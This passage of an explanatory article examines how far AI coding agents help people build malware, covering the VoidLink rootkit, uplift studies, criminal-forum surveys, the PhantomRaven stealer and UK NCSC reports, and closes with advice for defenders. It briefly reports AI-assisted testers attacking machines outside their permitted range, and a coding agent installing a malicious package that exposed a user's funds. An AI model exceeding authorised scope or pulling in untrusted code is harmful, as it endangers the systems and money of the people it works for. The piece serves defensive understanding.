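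The ten or so versions of that program are consistent with a developer who had little kernel expertise, although kernel experts also fail repeatedly at such work. Elastic overstates its case when it writes that the published analyses "demonstrate" what people with moderate knowledge can do. The files suggest that someone without kernel expertise could have made the rootkit, but they don't show that this developer lacked that expertise.

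Check Point's view depends more on VoidLink as a whole. Its researchers concluded that the workflow left testing, integration and refining the specifications to the developer. Integration probably took the most skill, because an implant, a C2 server and dozens of plugins can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Somebody had to notice such failures and work out which part caused them. But an agent can help with that too, and nobody has published a record of how the developer did it.

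VoidLink's faults don't settle the question either. Its developer left the control panel open and let any program with the secret marker request administrator rights from the rootkit. An experienced malware developer should know to avoid both mistakes but could still make them in a hurry, and VoidLink's developer was adding features almost daily.

### Why one case can't measure uplift

VoidLink doesn't show how much AI helped its developer, because there is no comparison with the same person working without it. If the developer could have built the same framework alone in a year, the agent saved perhaps ten months. But the agent may instead have made possible a rootkit that the developer could never have written alone, and the finished malware might look the same in either case.

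Failed attempts are also missing from the evidence, so VoidLink doesn't show how often an attempt like this succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people with some knowledge of Linux ask an agent for a malware framework, and only one gets something as good as VoidLink. Researchers find that one and hear nothing of the other 999. They would publish much the same report if 500 had succeeded and only one of them had carelessly left a server open.

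Check Point's partial rebuild of VoidLink doesn't fill these gaps, because professional researchers did it from finished specifications. A better test would be to give people of different skill levels the same rough notes, let a randomly chosen half use an agent, and compare the results. Few researchers would want to run it, since any participant who succeeded would have produced working malware.

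### Experiments with a comparison group

Penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, is easier to study. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical practice network, most of which was reachable only from the inside.

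The researchers checked every reported weakness against evidence of what the participant had done, and experts scored each one from 1 to 8 points for severity. People with AI found more valid weaknesses on more machines, and more of them found weaknesses on the internal machines. Given the same amount of time, the same agent alone didn't get into any of the internal machines. This suggests that the human and that model contributed different things, though a stronger model might have managed alone.

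However, the best individual score went to a participant without AI. The AI users also attacked machines outside the permitted range far more often. That is a serious fault in a penetration tester but matters less for a criminal, who has no permitted range. Still, a criminal risks being noticed with every extra attack.

The study is much better evidence than VoidLink of how much AI helps, because it compared each AI user with a similar participant who didn't have AI. But the average gain doesn't show whether beginners or experts gained more, and attacking a network for eight hours is very different from building malware for weeks.

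Two studies of capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, are more informative about beginners. At a live contest, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave the models more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), however, found that AI agents made it easier for novices to get started by giving the work a structure.

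Both can be right, since an agent may help a beginner take the first steps without helping them recognise a wrong answer. Players in a contest get confirmation when they have found the hidden text, but a malware developer gets none and may learn of a mistake only when a victim's security software raises an alarm.

### What criminals were doing with AI

In March 2026, Check Point Research published a survey of activity on criminal forums in January and February. Most users still asked models for malware without providing a plan or specification. Some with hacking experience sent a model a single list of requests ranging from ransomware to phishing kits.

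Many forum members were interested in running models on their own computers, which avoids moderation and account bans and keeps their requests private, but the results disappointed them. Members put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and the training time at 3 to 12 months, and complained that the models "hallucinate a lot". One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive" but still found commercial ones useful.

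Check Point found support for these complaints in tests by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source security research tool. Commercial models consistently produced code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while local models' output was "often broken". But some of the complaints were about old models, since two of the local models that Check Point saw criminals using date from 2023.

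The survey can't show how common VoidLink's method is, because, as Check Point warns, the most capable users leave few traces on open forums.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) gives a more sceptical account of AI's effect on cybercrime. Using several large collections of data from the criminal underground, it finds that until the end of 2025, AI mostly replaced copying code, checking for errors and looking up commands. Most of those who benefited were already skilled. Less skilled people found little use for vibe coding, in which a user describes a program and a model writes it, because ready-made scripts served them better.

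This makes sense for ordinary crime. A beginner who wants to extort money from the online shop can buy ransomware that already works, so they have little reason to spend weeks supervising an agent. Custom malware is more useful to attackers who need to stay hidden, and they tend to be more skilled already.

The study also argues that models probably won't replace hackers as teachers, because newcomers value the friendships and status of hacking communities as much as the knowledge. It suggests that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may be indirect, if AI puts skilled programmers out of work and some of them turn to crime.

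By 2026, according to the study, vibe coding had spread widely in the underground, but only skilled people used it effectively. The study appeared in March, so this finding covers a few months at most. Coding agents have improved greatly since November 2025, when VoidLink's developer probably began working with one, so somebody with the same notes would probably need less skill today. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer. Most of them used basic methods, such as trying exposed login details.

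### AI-written malware after VoidLink

Security companies attributed more malware to AI during 2026, but most of the published cases are smaller than VoidLink. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security told Zorz in November that, in her current job, she hadn't knowingly analysed any malware written fully by AI the way VoidLink was. She may have missed some, because her team concentrates on advertising fraud and compiled code hides many signs of AI. However, she has seen fraud campaigns grow from tens of apps to hundreds.

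PhantomRaven, which collects information from programmers' computers, is among the better-documented cases. It spread through more than 100 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. In September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike concluded with high confidence that its developer had probably used a language model, according to The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026). CrowdStrike cited wordy comments, placeholder code and statistical patterns in the text.

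This evidence is weaker than Check Point's, because people can also leave wordy comments and placeholders, and no conversation or planning document is known. PhantomRaven isn't really a successor to VoidLink, because researchers first reported it in October 2025.

PhantomRaven's developer claims to be a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds flaws in companies' systems and reports them for a reward. CrowdStrike traced the developer's activity back to November 2022 and found claims of rewards from at least nine organisations. It hadn't seen any of the collected data on sale, and thinks the developer used the malware only to find companies that would pay a reward. The developer told Endor Labs, another security company, much the same and denied any malicious intent. If the developer's history is genuine, PhantomRaven is another example of AI helping someone who already had some skill.

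The other cases mostly involve established groups. ReversingLabs says Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, makes heavy use of language models to produce malicious software packages. The packages have fooled AI coding agents more often than people. In February, an agent added one to a cryptocurrency trading program, which gave the attackers access to a user's funds. Amazon has also warned that generative AI helps North Korean hackers disguise malware in trusted software, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. PolySwarm relays Kaspersky's finding that another espionage group probably used AI to help create the small programs that start its infections.

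None of these groups needed AI to start writing malware. The cases therefore fit the view that AI speeds up people who can already carry out attacks, but groups like these also attract the most attention from researchers.

### What officials reported in late 2026

In September, according to Martin (2026), software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Then, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

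The attackers used software, intended for authorised tests, that lets an AI agent carry out much of an intrusion. Some combined it with cheap open models of the kind that had disappointed forum users at the start of the year. These are cases of AI conducting attacks, so they provide little evidence about how easy it has become to build malware.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would normally lack, but it still described "an uplift in capability". The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. A human intruder might never have noticed a key that the online shop's administrator left in a public file years ago, but an agent could find it in minutes.

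Reports of individual attacks fit this description. *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign had broken into at least 22 organisations since mid-October. Two of the flaws it exploited had been in public catalogues since 2024 and 2025.

Such agents are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warns that this may not last. VoidLink's developer put great effort into stealth, and an agent that searched as thoroughly as these and hid as well as VoidLink would be harder to deal with than either.

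A rise in attacks could mean that the same people are attacking more often or that new people have joined them. Officials have mostly described AI as speeding up existing attackers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the danger to "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" in a post quoted by The Record.

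However, the warnings have become more urgent. The NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*, predicted AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. In early December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, also from the NCSC, said that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation.

### What changes for defenders

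Analysts have long used the size and polish of malware to judge who made it. VoidLink's size and polish misled Check Point, and several familiar signs of who made a piece of malware are now weaker evidence.

| What analysts find | What it used to suggest | What else it may mean now |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of new lines within weeks | A team | One person with an agent |
| Competent code in several languages | Several specialists | One agent that can write all of them |
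| Detailed plans and progress reports | A managed organisation | Working instructions for an agent |
| A consistent style in every file | One author or strict management | One set of written rules |
| Careful kernel code | Years of experience | A patient tester with a model |

A large team may still have written malware like VoidLink, so analysts shouldn't assume that it came from one developer with an AI agent. They can learn more from evidence that an agent doesn't supply, such as who pays for the servers, whom the attackers choose as victims and what they do with stolen data. Collecting this evidence takes longer than reading code, and some of it exists only after an attack, so analysts often won't know who wrote new malware when they first report on it.

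The change also affects how companies rank threats. If one person can build a custom kernel rootkit in weeks, that person may use it on a small firm such as an online shop, which might once have assumed that anyone with such a tool would be after governments or banks.

Check Point advises assuming AI involvement by default, which for a security team mostly means expecting new malware to change quickly. When a company blocks one version, the developer may be able to have an agent rewrite the detected code within hours. Rules that recognise particular files, already a poor defence against rootkits, will go out of date even sooner. A leak like VoidLink's may not end a project, since anyone who copied the plans can give them to another agent.

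Much of the practical advice is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. VoidLink's operators still have to get into a server first, and the NCSC says established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But installing updates quickly matters more than it did. Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws. A company that installs updates once a quarter will be exposed for much of that time.

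Yu and colleagues found that people who used the same model tended to follow similar routes through the practice network, which may give defenders an advantage. A company could run a widely available agent against its own servers and fix the first weaknesses it finds, because attackers who use the same agent may well start there too.
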